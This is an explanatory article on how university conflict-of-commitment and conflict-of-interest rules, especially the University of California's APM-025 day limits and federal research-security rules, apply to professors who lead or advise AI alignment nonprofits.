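# Professors who lead or advise AI alignment nonprofits, and university conflict-of-commitment rules

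## The dual role and the idea of conflict of commitment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they do something else. Universities, AI companies and alignment nonprofits all work on it. Alignment nonprofits are those whose main work is research on making AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions. A nonprofit has no shareholders, relies mostly on donations and grants, and must spend what it receives on its purpose.

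Some of these organisations have a university professor in a leading or senior role. A professor who keeps a faculty post while leading, working for or advising an outside organisation holds a dual role. Universities had rules about outside work long before alignment nonprofits existed, because professors have long consulted, sat on boards and started companies. The rules limit the time a professor may spend elsewhere and require disclosure and, for certain roles, permission. They are based on the idea of conflict of commitment, which occurs when outside activities interfere with what a professor owes the university, chiefly time and attention.

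Three researchers show how differently such careers can run.

Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and is its chief executive. He also holds a post as associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. The Hertz Foundation, which made him a graduate fellow in 2012, lists both roles in an undated profile, *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*.

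Daniel Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and is now Director of Research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he left academia in early 2025 to take up that work, so he did not combine it with a university post.

Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is a full professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal. He is also Co-President and Scientific Director of LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build highly capable AI that is safe by design. His website also lists him as founder and scientific adviser of Mila, the Montréal AI institute, and holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research chair awarded by a Canadian research organisation.

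### Why a professor might want both

Universities are poorly suited to employing teams of engineers. Most people in a professor's laboratory are doctoral students, who need projects they can turn into a thesis and who leave after about five years. Modern alignment research often needs software that many people can rely on, maintained for years by staff whose careers do not depend on first-author papers. A professor can hire such staff with grant money, but the university's salary scales and hiring procedures apply, and the posts usually end with the grant. A nonprofit with available funds can make an engineer an offer within days, at a salary its own board has approved. It can also drop a project mid-year, which is hard to do when a student is two years into a thesis on it.

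The university's advantages are harder to buy. It brings in new students every year, some of whom become researchers in the field, and their degrees hold their value whether or not a particular nonprofit survives. It also offers tenure, a permanent post that the university can end only for serious cause or in narrow circumstances such as closing a department. A tenured professor who publishes a result that embarrasses a donor or an AI company therefore keeps a salary, while the chief executive of a nonprofit with three funders has much less protection.

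Another motive is independence from the companies. Bengio features an op-ed on the same site that is addressed to employees of the leading AI companies, and its headline is that those who prioritise safety should leave. Anyone persuaded by that argument still needs somewhere to do research on large AI systems, and a nonprofit tied to a university through its director is one option.

Universities have reasons to let professors hold both roles. George Mason University's *Conflict of Commitment*, a policy page from a public university in Virginia, encourages faculty to take on outside professional activities that add to knowledge or advance the university's mission. An outside professional activity is professional work for a party other than the university, paid or unpaid, so running an alignment nonprofit qualifies. The difficulty is the amount of work, because the nonprofit's advantages depend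 on someone putting in the time to run it.

### What the tie consists of

Professors' biographies tend to list their university and nonprofit affiliations side by side, even though the arrangements can be very different.

A chief executive, Steinhardt's role at Transluce, is responsible for everything, including raising money, hiring and dismissing staff, keeping the accounts in order, and answering to the board. If a funding crisis comes in the middle of the teaching term, the chief executive has to deal with it then. A research director, Murfet's title at Timaeus, chooses the scientific programme and supervises the researchers, while someone else usually handles administration such as payroll. Bengio directs the science at LawZero and is also its co-president.

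A nonprofit's board may meet only four or five times a year, but it hires the chief executive, approves the budget and carries final responsibility for the organisation. Under American nonprofit law, board members also owe the organisation a duty of loyalty, so they must put its interests first when they act as directors. An adviser gives opinions, which the organisation may ignore, and ordinarily owes no such duty. Bengio is an adviser at Mila, and the Hertz Foundation profile also lists Steinhardt as a technical adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder. Some advisers are unpaid and others receive substantial fees, so the title alone does not indicate whether an adviser is paid.

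In the two remaining forms, the university changes the terms of the professor's employment. A professor on unpaid leave has the university's approval to be absent and can work for the nonprofit full time. The university pays no salary during the leave but keeps the post open. A joint appointment is a post shared by two institutions under an agreement that divides the duties and usually the pay.

People use the term "joint appointment" loosely. A professor who is "jointly at" a university and a nonprofit often has a separate agreement with each, while the two institutions have no agreement with each other. Under university rules, that professor has one appointment and one outside activity. In a real joint appointment, the institutions agree on which courses the professor will stop teaching, which employer pays for which months, and who owns the results. Work for the second institution is then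 part of the job. Without such an agreement, the professor has the same university duties as a full-time colleague and does the nonprofit work in addition to them. Professors' titles, including Steinhardt's and Bengio's, don't show whether the two institutions have signed an agreement.

### Two kinds of conflict

Universities define conflict of commitment in similar ways, but they differ on whether the appearance of interference is enough. Columbia University's *Conflict of Commitment* says it arises from "competing demands upon the time and energy" of a member of the university that would interfere with that person's ability to meet university responsibilities. Under Duke University's *Individual Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment in Research*, a conflict may arise even when outside commitments only "might appear to compromise" a faculty member's ability to do the job. Stony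 Brook University's *Conflict of Commitment* covers both actual interference and the reasonable appearance of it.

The difference matters for a professor who teaches every class, reads every thesis chapter on time, serves on the usual committees and directs a nonprofit research organisation in the evenings and at weekends. This professor probably has no conflict under Columbia's wording, because nothing suffers, but may have one under Duke's, because a colleague who sees both titles could reasonably wonder how one person manages both jobs. Such a professor has to do the work and be able to show that it gets done.

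A conflict of interest is a situation in which an outside interest, usually financial, could bias a professional decision. American federal policy defines it narrowly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33*, which set government-wide policy on research security in January 2021, defines it as a financial interest or relationship, held by the researcher or the researcher's spouse or dependent children, that could directly and significantly affect how research is designed, carried out, reported or funded. Duke's definition is wider because it refers to a "relationship with an outside entity" without saying that the relationship must involve money.

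Both terms describe situations that a professor can be in without having done anything wrong. Stony Brook states that most outside professional activities are not conflicts of commitment, and it presents disclosure as a way to find the few that need managing.

A rough way to keep the two apart is to ask how much time the outside role takes and how much money it brings.

| | Little or no money | Substantial money |
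|---|---|---|
| **Little time** | Unpaid adviser, a few days a year: usually neither conflict | Well-paid adviser, a few days a year: possible conflict of interest |
| **Much time** | Unpaid chief executive: possible conflict of commitment | Salaried chief executive or research director: possibly both |

The distinction also determines which remedies a university can use. The Department of Energy's *Financial Assistance Regulations* (2026), a rule for institutions that seek or hold the department's research grants, lists ways to handle a conflict. Several of them address bias: disclosing the interest in publications, appointing an independent monitor, changing the project plan, and removing the conflicted person from part of the project. None of these gives the university more of the professor's time. Disclosure, the standard treatment for a conflict of interest, does little for a student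 whose supervisor is always away. If a professor is short of time, the remedies that help are two that appear later in the list, reducing the commitment and ending the relationship.

Alignment nonprofits fall towards the left of the grid more often than start-up companies do. A professor who founds a company usually owns part of it, and under the Department of Energy's rule any equity in a company without publicly traded shares is a "significant financial interest". Nobody can own equity in a nonprofit, so the interests that can still count as significant are pay above $5,000 over twelve months (excluding anything the professor has already disclosed as research support) and certain paid travel. The question most founder-professors in industry face, whether their research will make their shares more valuable, therefore has no direct counterpart at a nonprofit, but both roles raise the same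 question about the professor's time.

### Where the grid holds and where it fails

The first case is a professor who runs an alignment nonprofit for thirty hours a week without a salary. The lack of pay is irrelevant to conflict of commitment, though people sometimes assume that unpaid work is the professor's own affair. Every university definition quoted above depends on whether the professor can still do the job, and the nonprofit takes thirty hours a week with or without a salary.

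Whether this professor also has a conflict of interest is less clear than the grid suggests. Because the professor receives no salary and holds no shares, there appears to be no conflict under the White House memorandum. Under the Department of Energy's rule, there could be one for two reasons. First, if the nonprofit pays for a flight to a conference connected with the professor's university work, that is a significant financial interest unless the professor has already disclosed it as support. The rule exempts travel paid for by American governments, universities and research institutes affiliated with universities, but not by independent nonprofits. Second, the rule's examples of situations that may create a conflict of interest include an executive position in a "company" that stands to benefit from the funded work, though it is uncertain whether "company" includes a nonprofit corporation.

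Duke's broader wording avoids that puzzle and probably captures the concern better. A professor who is a nonprofit's chief executive wants the organisation to survive. If its next grant depends on one method for auditing AI systems, and the professor's university laboratory is about to publish a test of that method, this interest could bias the professor's judgement even without any personal financial gain.

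In the second case, the reverse of the first, an adviser gives a nonprofit two days a year and receives $50,000. Two days are less than one per cent of a working year, too little for any department to notice. The fee is ten times the federal threshold, but it creates a conflict of interest only if it could also affect the adviser's research directly and significantly. An adviser whose university work is on the statistics of crop yields most likely has no conflict, while one whose laboratory evaluates the nonprofit's software clearly does. The grid works well for this case if one considers the fee's possible effect on the research as well as its size.

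It handles the third case badly. Suppose an AI company lets a nonprofit examine a model before release, on condition that everyone involved keeps the findings confidential. A professor who advises the nonprofit signs the agreement and then learns that a technique for detecting deception fails on the new model. One of the professor's doctoral students is spending a second year on that technique. The agreement bars the professor from telling the student, the department, or the agency that funds the student's project.

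This arrangement may have taken an hour and paid nothing, which puts it in the corner of the grid marked "usually neither conflict". Yet it is the only one of the three cases in which the professor cannot satisfy both sides. An overworked chief executive can give something up or sleep less, but someone who owes silence to one organisation and candour to another must fail one of them. The problem begins when the professor signs the agreement, even if they have not yet withheld anything.

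### The broader federal definition

American federal policy defines conflict of commitment broadly enough to cover this case. The White House memorandum defines it as a situation in which a person accepts or incurs "conflicting obligations between or among multiple employers or other entities". The memorandum acknowledges that many institutions define the term by time and effort, and it includes that sense. It also includes other conflicting obligations, such as a duty to share information improperly with someone or to withhold it from an employer or a funding agency.

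The wider wording was a response to foreign governments, not nonprofits. The memorandum is about those governments, China above all, obtaining American research through scientists who held a second and sometimes secret position abroad. Counting hours would not catch this, since a scientist could meet every commitment of time to an American university and still owe a foreign institute first sight of the results. Government rules at the time offered few alternatives. The Public Health Service's regulations on financial conflicts, which many universities had used as a model, dated from 1995 and were revised in 2011. Neither version mentioned conflict of commitment or the time researchers spend on outside activities.

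The Department of Energy has now written the broad definition into binding regulation. Its rule, published on 16 July 2026, applies to obligations "whether foreign or domestic", so it covers a second post in San Francisco as well as one in Shanghai. The rule's examples of what may create a conflict of commitment include current or pending employment and titled positions of every sort, whether paid or voluntary, full-time or part-time, adjunct, visiting or honorary. The 2021 memorandum gave almost the same list of positions, but as things for researchers to disclose. The rule's list clearly includes an unpaid chief executive, and very likely an adviser with a formal title.

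Universities objected while the rule was still a proposal. The Association of American Universities and two allied bodies asked the department to move the examples from the regulation into guidance and to delete those about sharing and withholding information. They also asked it to remove pending employment, arguing that employers have no practical way to spot this conflict because researchers do not normally tell them they are looking for another job. The University of California, Steinhardt's employer, and many other institutions supported these comments.

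The Department of Energy kept all of the disputed text. It said that including examples saves people from consulting several documents, and that obligations to improperly share or withhold information put the integrity of funded projects at significant risk. On pending employment, it said that the researcher is responsible for reporting a prospective job if the job in fact creates a conflict. The universities seem to be right about this last point in practice, because mainly scrupulous researchers will follow a rule when nobody can check whether they comply. A professor negotiating to leave for an alignment nonprofit would have to decide alone whether the negotiation had already become a conflict.

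The definition is unclear about whether ordinary confidentiality agreements count. The regulation's example is a duty "to improperly share information with, or to withhold information from" the researcher's employer or the department. Read literally, "improperly" applies only to sharing, so any duty to withhold information would qualify, including the ordinary non-disclosure agreement that lets outside researchers examine an unreleased model. In its reply to the universities, the department wrote of obligations "to improperly share or withhold", as though the word applied to both. This second reading is more sensible, since consultants sign such agreements all the time and treating each one as a threat to research integrity would be unworkable, but the regulation itself does not settle the question. A professor offered such an agreement would be wise to ask before signing whether it permits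 telling the university that it exists.

The rule covers only institutions that apply for or hold Energy Department awards, the people who direct the funded projects, and others whom the department designates. A professor with no connection to such an award is subject to the university's own policy and any other funder's terms. The rule took effect on 17 August 2026, but the next day the Department of Energy (2026) notified its grant officers that existing awards would keep their old terms until the department amended them, and that it was considering a later compliance deadline.

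Some universities have adopted the broad idea of conflict of commitment in their own policies. George Mason's definition covers "conflicting obligations between or among the University and other entities", which is the federal wording with the university added. Columbia still defines the conflict in terms of time and energy. The choice of definition affects who judges a case. At Columbia, the school or department does most of the judging because it knows what its faculty are supposed to be doing. A department head can tell whether a professor has been showing up, but has no particular skill in reading a confidentiality agreement. At Stony Brook, the Office of Research Security coordinates research-related cases.

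### Samsa on why the idea confuses people

In *"No more than one day per week" seems simple enough*, Gregory Samsa of Duke University (2020) asked why a rule that anyone can state in a few words leaves so many people unsure of its purpose. This is partly because conflict of interest and conflict of commitment are closely related. Samsa started from a definition from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, that covers both: the risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions concerning a primary one. For a professor, the primary interest is the university's work, and a nonprofit's fees or deadlines can interfere with it. The institute recommended considering the two conflicts separately because their circumstances and risks differ, and Samsa set out to provide the missing framework for conflict of commitment in a form that different universities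 could share.

Samsa proposes distinguishing conflicts of interest from conflicts of commitment by scale, rather than by whether they involve money or time. A conflict of interest is one relationship affecting one action, while a conflict of commitment is the net effect of several relationships, or any effect on the professor's overall ability to do the job. He argues that a university should worry about outside relationships that might create a "dual loyalty" or cast doubt on a professor's ability to meet their primary responsibility to the institution, and that either the hours or the pay can have that effect.

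This gives different answers from the grid in at least two situations. In one, a professor advises five nonprofits, unpaid, for eight days a year each. Each role belongs in the harmless corner of the grid, but together they take forty days, and a university that reviews each role separately as it comes in may never add them up. On Samsa's account, the total is what matters. Bengio's public titles show how many roles a prominent researcher can accumulate. Besides his roles at the university, LawZero and Mila, he chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on a scientific advisory board of the United Nations. The hours each role takes are not clear from the list, and some of the roles may well count as part of a professor's ordinary public service.

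The other situation is the adviser with the $50,000 fee, which the grid can classify only as a conflict of interest. If the fee exceeded the professor's university salary and the work still took two days, Samsa's test would begin to point to a conflict of commitment as well, because a person who earns most of their income elsewhere may start to regard the university as the side job. Whether that happens depends on the person, and no form can measure it. "Dual loyalty" describes the concern accurately but gives an administrator very little to check, which is a real weakness in the proposal.

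The confidential agreement only partly fits Samsa's framework. The issue is loyalty, but he traces divided loyalty to the amount of time or pay, and the agreement involves hardly any of either. The federal definition fits the agreement better because it is based on what a person has promised. It applies less well to the five small advisory roles, unless their demands on the professor's time conflict.

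A limit on days cannot detect most conflicts of commitment. A professor can stay well within the limit and still be devoted to another organisation, or exceed it in a productive year without neglecting anyone. The limit is attractive because both the professor and the university can count days, and many American universities start from some version of the one-day-a-week rule in Samsa's title.

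## How much outside time a professor may take

Washington University in St. Louis has let professors outside the medical school spend an average of one day a week on external professional work since the 1940s, according to its faculty handbook. The university is concerned only with whether this work takes too much time from their normal duties, not with how much they earn from it.

### Where one day a week came from

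Accounts usually trace the rule to MIT, where a "one-fifth rule" settled a dispute over whether professors should consult for industry at all. Critics could have tried to end consulting as a conflict of interest, but the compromise allowed it up to a clear limit. Other American universities adopted the same fraction.

That account is hard to reconcile with a January 1963 report in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, that many colleges limited their professors' outside time but Harvard and MIT did not. Nathan Frank, the physicist who chaired the committee reviewing MIT's policy, defended the outside work, arguing that the country needed more top talent than it had. P. W. Cherington, a professor of business administration, thought it almost inevitable that consultants would sometimes take on too much, and suggested working eighty hours a week as one solution. Both accounts could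 be true if the one-fifth rule was a custom at MIT that nobody enforced, or one that lapsed when government and industry wanted more scientists. Washington University's practice is firmer evidence that the norm existed about two decades or more before the national faculty survey of 1969, so the norm cannot have come from the survey.

Some academics objected to any such rule. In 1931 the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine printed an argument from Harvard that universities should treat teachers as they treat students. A college demands good work from students and doesn't use prohibitions to control the rest of their time. Universities should likewise appoint and promote good teachers and scholars and then leave them alone. This is still a good argument against counting days, because it is based on what the university gets from a professor rather than on what the professor does elsewhere. It is weaker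 for tenured professors, because the university has few rewards left to withhold after their final promotion.

By 1966 Harvard had an unwritten rule that no professor should spend more than 20 per cent of their time consulting. Under a written guideline, professors who believed that their outside research conflicted with their university work were to report to the dean. According to The Harvard Crimson, John Dunlop, dean from 1969 to 1973, could not recall a single case, and Henry Rosovsky, a later dean, remembered only a couple. Rosovsky told the Crimson (1978) that the rule was "in practical terms very generous" and that violations would surprise him. But because only professors who saw a conflict were expected to report, the deans could have heard of few cases even if others were exceeding the limit.

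### What the surveys found

The Carnegie Commission's 1969 survey of American faculty asked about both paid and unpaid consulting. Science for the People, a magazine produced by politically radical scientists, reported that 41 per cent of faculty spent between 1 and 10 per cent of their working time consulting. That is at most half a day in a five-day week, well within the one-day norm.

Boyer and Lewis (1984), in *Faculty Consulting*, reviewed the research on paid work. In one set of studies, 37 per cent of faculty consulted for pay in an average week, 19 per cent averaged more than half a day, and 6 per cent averaged more than a day. The figures did not change between 1969 and 1975. Boyer and Lewis give the 6 per cent as a share of all faculty, so about one in six of those who consulted for pay went over a day a week.

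Other studies in the same review reported different figures. In one, the share of faculty at four-year institutions who received consulting fees rose from 13 per cent in 1962 to 48 per cent in 1975. In another, more than 54 per cent of faculty at major universities did some paid consulting in a normal week, and 16 per cent spent more than a tenth of the week on it. The results probably differ partly because the questions did. For example, a professor who does one paid consultation a year receives a consulting fee that year but doesn't consult in a normal week.

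Prominent professors may have done much more outside work than the averages suggest. Science for the People cited a survey in which nearly half of Harvard's senior professors had outside incomes above a third of their salaries. It also quoted a leading economist at an Ivy League university who charged about $200 a day and made as much as $12,000 a year in extra income. If all of that money was earned at the daily rate, it represents sixty days of work, or more than one day a week over a full year.

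These figures suggest that the norm caused so little trouble because it allowed more outside work than most professors did, so it inconvenienced only a minority. They also show that people had consulting in mind. A consultant takes on a defined job, finishes it and can decline the next one, while someone responsible for an organisation and its staff cannot work that way. Carol Frances noticed this difference in later American data, in an encyclopaedia entry called *Faculty Consulting* (the same short title as Boyer and Lewis's article). The share of faculty with consulting income was 24 per cent in 1987 and about 20 per cent in both 1992 and 1998, while the share with income from their own businesses was growing. Frances thought the consultant might be turning into an entrepreneur. A professor who founds an alignment nonprofit has no business income to report, but has a working week much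 more like an entrepreneur's than a consultant's.

### The University of California's limit

The University of California sets the norm as a fixed number of days in section 025 of its Academic Personnel Manual (APM-025). The rule applies to Steinhardt as a professor at UC Berkeley.

The University of California's *Second Systemwide Review of Proposed Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2022) contains a draft policy, circulated for comment that September, that would let professors on academic-year appointments (about nine months) spend up to 39 days a year on outside professional activities. Those on fiscal-year appointments (twelve months) could spend up to 48. The university revised the draft again before issuing it, but the covering letter to the final policy, *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023), does not include the time limits in its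 list of main revisions. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*, last modified in October 2024, after the new policy took effect, gives the same limits.

Both numbers come to about one day a week. Nine months contain 39 weeks, and twelve months contain 52. The figure of 48 presumably leaves out about four weeks of holiday.

Unused days expire at the end of the year, so a professor who does no outside work in one year still has only 39 days in the next. Professors should also spread the days evenly over their periods of service, though one clause of the draft describes this as expected and another only as encouraged. The annual maximum is firm, and a professor who needs more days must get written approval before using them.

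UCLA's Q&A for faculty, *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities*, says the policy covers outside professional work whether or not it is paid. The limit on days applies to both paid and unpaid activities in Categories I and II, which include outside jobs, executive posts and consulting. Refereeing papers and speaking at academic conferences fall into Category III and don't count toward the limit.

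The University of California draft measures outside time in days, but "a day" is a matter of "common sense and customary practice", and its meaning may vary by campus and discipline. At UC Santa Cruz, six hours in front of students generally count as one day of additional teaching, excluding preparation time. UCLA makes professors responsible for keeping track of "chunks of time". UC Merced's *An Overview of APM 025 Conflict of Commitment and Related Policies* converts the limits into hours, 312 for academic-year faculty and 384 for fiscal-year faculty, and caps the time professors may report at eight hours for any one day.

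Whether time is counted in days or hours matters a great deal to a professor who runs an organisation. Half an hour spent answering the nonprofit's messages on every weekday of the academic year comes to 97.5 hours under Merced's rules, nearly a third of the annual allowance. A count in days might leave that time out, since half an hour is not a day of work. But because Merced counts at most eight hours a day, a professor who works twelve hours for the nonprofit on each of 39 days reports only 312 of the 468 hours.

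Evenings and weekends probably count toward a full-time professor's limit, since the draft makes no exception for them. It mentions "normal University working hours" only in the clause for people on reduced appointments, who may do additional outside work in the time they haven't committed to the university. The more natural reading is that the drafters exempted this time because everyone else's outside work counts whenever they do it. Merced's instruction about "any given day" supports this reading, since it would include Saturdays. One could also argue from the clause that the whole limit applies only to working hours, which would leave a full-time professor's Saturdays free as well. If evenings and weekends do count, the unpaid chief executive with a thirty-hour week uses 1,170 hours in an academic year, almost four times the limit, even by working only at those times.

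### The arithmetic of a year

The 39 days cover only the academic year. In summer, an academic-year professor may do any amount of outside work unless the university is paying them additional salary for those months. Many professors take this "summer salary". While they receive it, they are again limited to one day of outside work a week. These days are separate from the 39, and professors cannot carry unused days from term into summer.

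A year has 52 weeks and so 260 weekdays, ignoring holidays. The academic year takes up 39 of those weeks, or 195 weekdays, and the summer takes the other 13, or 65 weekdays. If the university pays the professor for *w* weeks of the summer, the number of weekdays open to outside work is

39 + *w* + 5(13 − *w*) = 104 − 4*w*.

The first term is the allowance for the academic year, the second is one day for each paid summer week, and the third is all five weekdays of each unpaid summer week. A paid summer week therefore leaves a professor four fewer days for outside work than an unpaid one.

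| Situation | Academic year | Summer | Total | Share of 260 weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic-year professor, no summer salary | 39 | 65 | 104 | 40% |
| Same, with nine weeks of summer salary | 39 | 29 | 68 | 26% |
| Same, with all 13 weeks paid | 39 | 13 | 52 | 20% |
| Fiscal-year professor | – | – | 48 | 18% |
| Full-time director of a nonprofit | 195 | 65 | 260 | 100% |

"One day a week" can therefore mean anything from less than a fifth of the year to two-fifths of it, depending on the type of appointment and who pays the professor over the summer. The difference between the first two rows is 36 days, nearly as much as the whole allowance for the academic year. A nonprofit that wants more of its founder's time can pay the founder for the summer. The founder can then afford to turn down the university's summer salary and work five days a week for the nonprofit instead of one.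 The founder still needs any permission the role requires, since UC Merced points out that approval requirements continue through the summer even when the time limit does not.

Even in the most favourable row, the professor has only 104 days a year for outside work. A full-time director works 260 days, and a half-time director works 130. The professor can work full time during an unpaid summer, but only one day a week during the other 39 weeks, when the university is in term.

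An organisation can't fit its needs to that calendar. Suppose a large funder withdraws in October and the professor, as chief executive, spends three full weeks finding a replacement. That uses 15 of the 39 days and leaves 24 for the remaining 36 weeks of the academic year, or about two days every three weeks. The professor can't use the following summer's 65 days in October. Even with enough days left, the professor couldn't be completely absent for those three weeks. Faculty at UC Santa Cruz must keep a significant presence on campus, meet their classes, hold office hours and share committee work in every quarter of active service, and the systemwide draft contains the same duties. A professor who has used only ten outside days can still breach these duties.

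Smaller roles fit more easily within the limit. An adviser who gives a nonprofit two days a month uses 18 days in the academic year. A research director could manage on one day a week if somebody else hired the staff and dealt with the funders, though one day is little supervision for a team that works full time. Advisers can also exceed the limit. The professor with five small advisory posts is one day over if all forty days fall in term.

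Whether a professor is within the rules depends on how many days the outside work takes and whether the university has approved more than 39. A chief executive's title doesn't show either, so Steinhardt's titles at Berkeley and Transluce don't establish whether he is within the rules.

### How other universities count

Most American limits resemble California's. According to Frances, a typical faculty contract allows one day a week, ten hours a week, or four days a month. Over a nine-month year, these come to 39 days, almost 49 eight-hour days, and 36 days respectively, though people treat them as versions of the same rule.

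Under MIT's current guidance (MIT, 2025), faculty and senior researchers may spend up to 20 per cent of their "Institutional Time" on outside professional activities, paid or unpaid. The limit is 10 per cent for principal researchers and eight hours a week for graduate students. Institutional Time is the time "generally required" to fulfil one's responsibilities to MIT, which is hard to measure for a professor. If the job generally takes 40 hours a week, the allowance is eight hours, and if it takes 60, the allowance is 12. Over 39 weeks, those allowances total 312 and 468 hours.

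The guidance is also confusing about when outside work should happen. It defines the permitted time as a fraction of Institutional Time, but elsewhere requires outside work to happen outside Institutional Time. A professor could never satisfy both rules if they were taken literally. MIT presumably means that the permitted fifth comes out of the working week and that the rest of the week belongs to MIT. It is still unclear whether a Sunday spent on a nonprofit's grant application counts toward the fifth. The point hardly matters for anyone who wants to run a nonprofit, since MIT also bars people with full-time appointments from holding titles such as CEO or president.

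Northeastern University's *Faculty Outside Professional Activities* encourages full-time faculty who want outside work to arrange their schedules so that they can be away from campus for the equivalent of one day in the five-day week, with no change to their university workload. George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* permits up to one working day of outside work a week, averaged over the academic year, as long as it doesn't interfere with university duties.

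| University | Limit | Basis of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| University of California | 39 or 48 days a year | Days, or hours at Merced, spread evenly |
| MIT | 20% for faculty | Time generally required for MIT duties |
| Northeastern | Equivalent of one day a week | Regular five-day week in the contract period |
| George Washington | One working day a week | Average over the academic year |
| Washington University in St. Louis | One day a week | Average |

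Averaging is the most useful of these features for someone running an organisation. Under George Washington's wording, a professor could spend three weeks on the October funding crisis and then stay away from the nonprofit until February to compensate, provided that the teaching got done. California's preference for even use makes that pattern harder to defend. Northeastern's wording is the most favourable to a professor who works at weekends, because it refers to time away from campus "during the regular five-day week", which seems to exclude Saturday and Sunday. On that reading, a professor could work 39 weekdays and 39 Saturdays in one academic year, while the natural reading of California's rule would allow 39 days in total.

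Northeastern's remark about workload is relevant to other universities too. The allowance lets professors be absent but doesn't reduce their duties. A professor who takes the full day each week has to fit five days of university work into the other four, or work on weekends. Cherington's eighty-hour week was one way to manage this in 1963, and it probably still is for many people with two roles.

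### Does the evidence support a limit of one-fifth?

A 20 per cent limit would have an empirical basis if teaching or research got noticeably worse at about that point. The broadest evidence on this comes from the 1999 National Survey of Postsecondary Faculty, which Frances used to compare American faculty who earned consulting or freelance income with those who did not. There was little sign that consultants neglect their jobs. Faculty who spent more hours a week with students were generally more likely to have consulting income. The link with research money was stronger. Under 20 per cent of faculty with less than $10,000 in outside grants and contracts earned consulting income, against almost 40 per cent of those with $100,000 or more. Consultants also reported more curriculum development, mentoring and administrative work.

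However, faculty with consulting income were less likely to attend faculty meetings, hold office hours and grade papers. Frances concluded that they were busier and disliked the bureaucratic side of academic life, but were not shortchanging their students. That conclusion is too generous, because students depend on office hours and grading, and the University of California names office hours among the duties that outside work must not interfere with.

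The survey's larger weakness is that it compares different people at one moment. Consulting income was more common among engineers (33 per cent) than in the humanities (15 per cent), and more common among faculty paid $85,000 to $100,000 (34 per cent) than among those paid $25,000 to $40,000 (about 15 per cent). Frances observes that older and tenured faculty with established reputations get more chances to consult. The same people tend to win large grants. A senior engineer may therefore have both a large grant and a consulting contract without either having led to the other, and might have produced still more research with no clients. Grant income is also a poor substitute for counting publications or judging their quality.

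These comparisons also don't show how much outside work is too much. They separate people with some consulting income from people with none, so a professor who gave one paid talk is in the same group as one who was away two days a week. They don't count unpaid work, such as leading a nonprofit without a salary. At most, the results are evidence against banning outside work. They are compatible with a safe limit of 10 per cent or of 30, and the right limit may well differ between a professor who lectures to 400 undergraduates and one who mainly runs a research group.

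The case for one-fifth is practical. One day a week is easy to count, it leaves four-fifths of the week to the university, and most professors spent far less time than that on outside work. Finding a better-founded number would require comparing the same professors' outside hours with their teaching and publications over several years. Some institutions have collected part of this data. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Biennial Governance Report on Faculty Consulting Activities* (2003) is one of a series in which the state's public universities had to account for faculty consulting every two years, and the regents' concerns included time management. Professors at UC Merced now enter their outside hours in the University of California's online tracking system, so that university may already have much of the data for such a study.

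## Which outside roles need permission

At the University of California, a professor who stays far below the limit on days may still need permission for an outside role, depending on the kind of role. A professor needs prior approval, meaning written permission before starting, to run a nonprofit for ten days a year, but not to consult for thirty days.

### The three categories

APM-025 divides outside professional activities into three categories by how likely they are to cause a conflict of commitment. Professors need prior approval for Category I activities and must report them each year. They only have to report Category II activities, and Category III activities require neither.

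UCLA's *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo (APM 025)* sets out the current lists. Category I includes:

- teaching, doing research or administering a grant for an organisation outside the university;
- outside employment;
- founding or co-founding a company;
- holding an executive or managerial position;
- accepting an honorary, visiting, adjunct or other appointment at an outside university or research institute, paid or unpaid;
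- joining or applying to a foreign government's talent recruitment programme.

Category II includes consulting, sitting on a board of directors, giving workshops for industry and doing extra teaching that the university pays for. Category III includes reviewing manuscripts, speaking at academic conferences and writing scholarly works.

The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020), an earlier version of the policy, places an activity in Category I if it uses the professor's professional expertise on behalf of a third party, requires a significant professional commitment, or does both. When an activity fits more than one category, the stricter one applies. UC Merced's *Overview of APM* (2024) repeats that rule for the current version. The rule matters at small nonprofits, where one person often does several jobs.

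The University of California's 2022 draft would have widened Category I to require approval for outside jobs and executive posts even when they were unrelated to the professor's field. Michael Brown, then acting vice provost, argued in the covering letter that an activity's subject doesn't affect whether it interferes with university duties. He was right, but reviewers objected, and the final policy kept the old distinction. A statistician who directs an alignment nonprofit therefore needs approval, while a medieval historian who manages its payroll may not, even if both jobs take the same number of hours.

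### Where the alignment roles fall

| Role at the nonprofit | Likely category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | I | Executive position |
| Research director | I | Managerial position, and research for an outside organisation |
| Co-founder with no continuing post | Probably I | Depends on whether "company" includes a nonprofit |
| Board member | II | Board service |
| Unpaid adviser | II | Consulting, unless there is a formal appointment or research |
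| Mentor in a fellowship programme | Usually I | Sustained teaching or research supervision |

Chief executive is the role that most clearly needs permission. The policy exempts executive posts only in professional societies, such as a national association of statisticians. Those societies are mostly nonprofits, so they wouldn't need an exemption if the rule didn't cover nonprofit executives. Herbie Lee (2024), in *Policy Reminders for Outside Professional Activities*, told faculty at UC Santa Cruz that an activity's category depends on its nature, regardless of whether it is paid.

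Steinhardt's post at Transluce is therefore a Category I activity, which requires approval if his appointment is 50 percent or more. The public record doesn't show his appointment percentage or what approval he has, if any. Campuses don't appear to publish individual approvals, so the absence of a public one isn't evidence that he lacks approval.

A research director's job falls into Category I for several reasons, even if someone else is chief executive. The director manages researchers, does research for an outside organisation and probably has an appointment at what most people would call a research institute. Murfet's post at Timaeus and Bengio's at LawZero would need approval if the two men were professors in California.

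Board members are in Category II although they carry final responsibility for the organisation, presumably because boards meet rarely. UCLA's *Appendix 19*, its Q&A for faculty, leaves unpaid service on a nonprofit's board out of Category II, but the 2025-26 memo lists board service without that exception. A professor there would be safer reporting the seat. If the chief executive resigns and the chair of the board steps in to run the organisation, the chair then holds an executive position and needs approval, because the policy has no exemption for emergencies.

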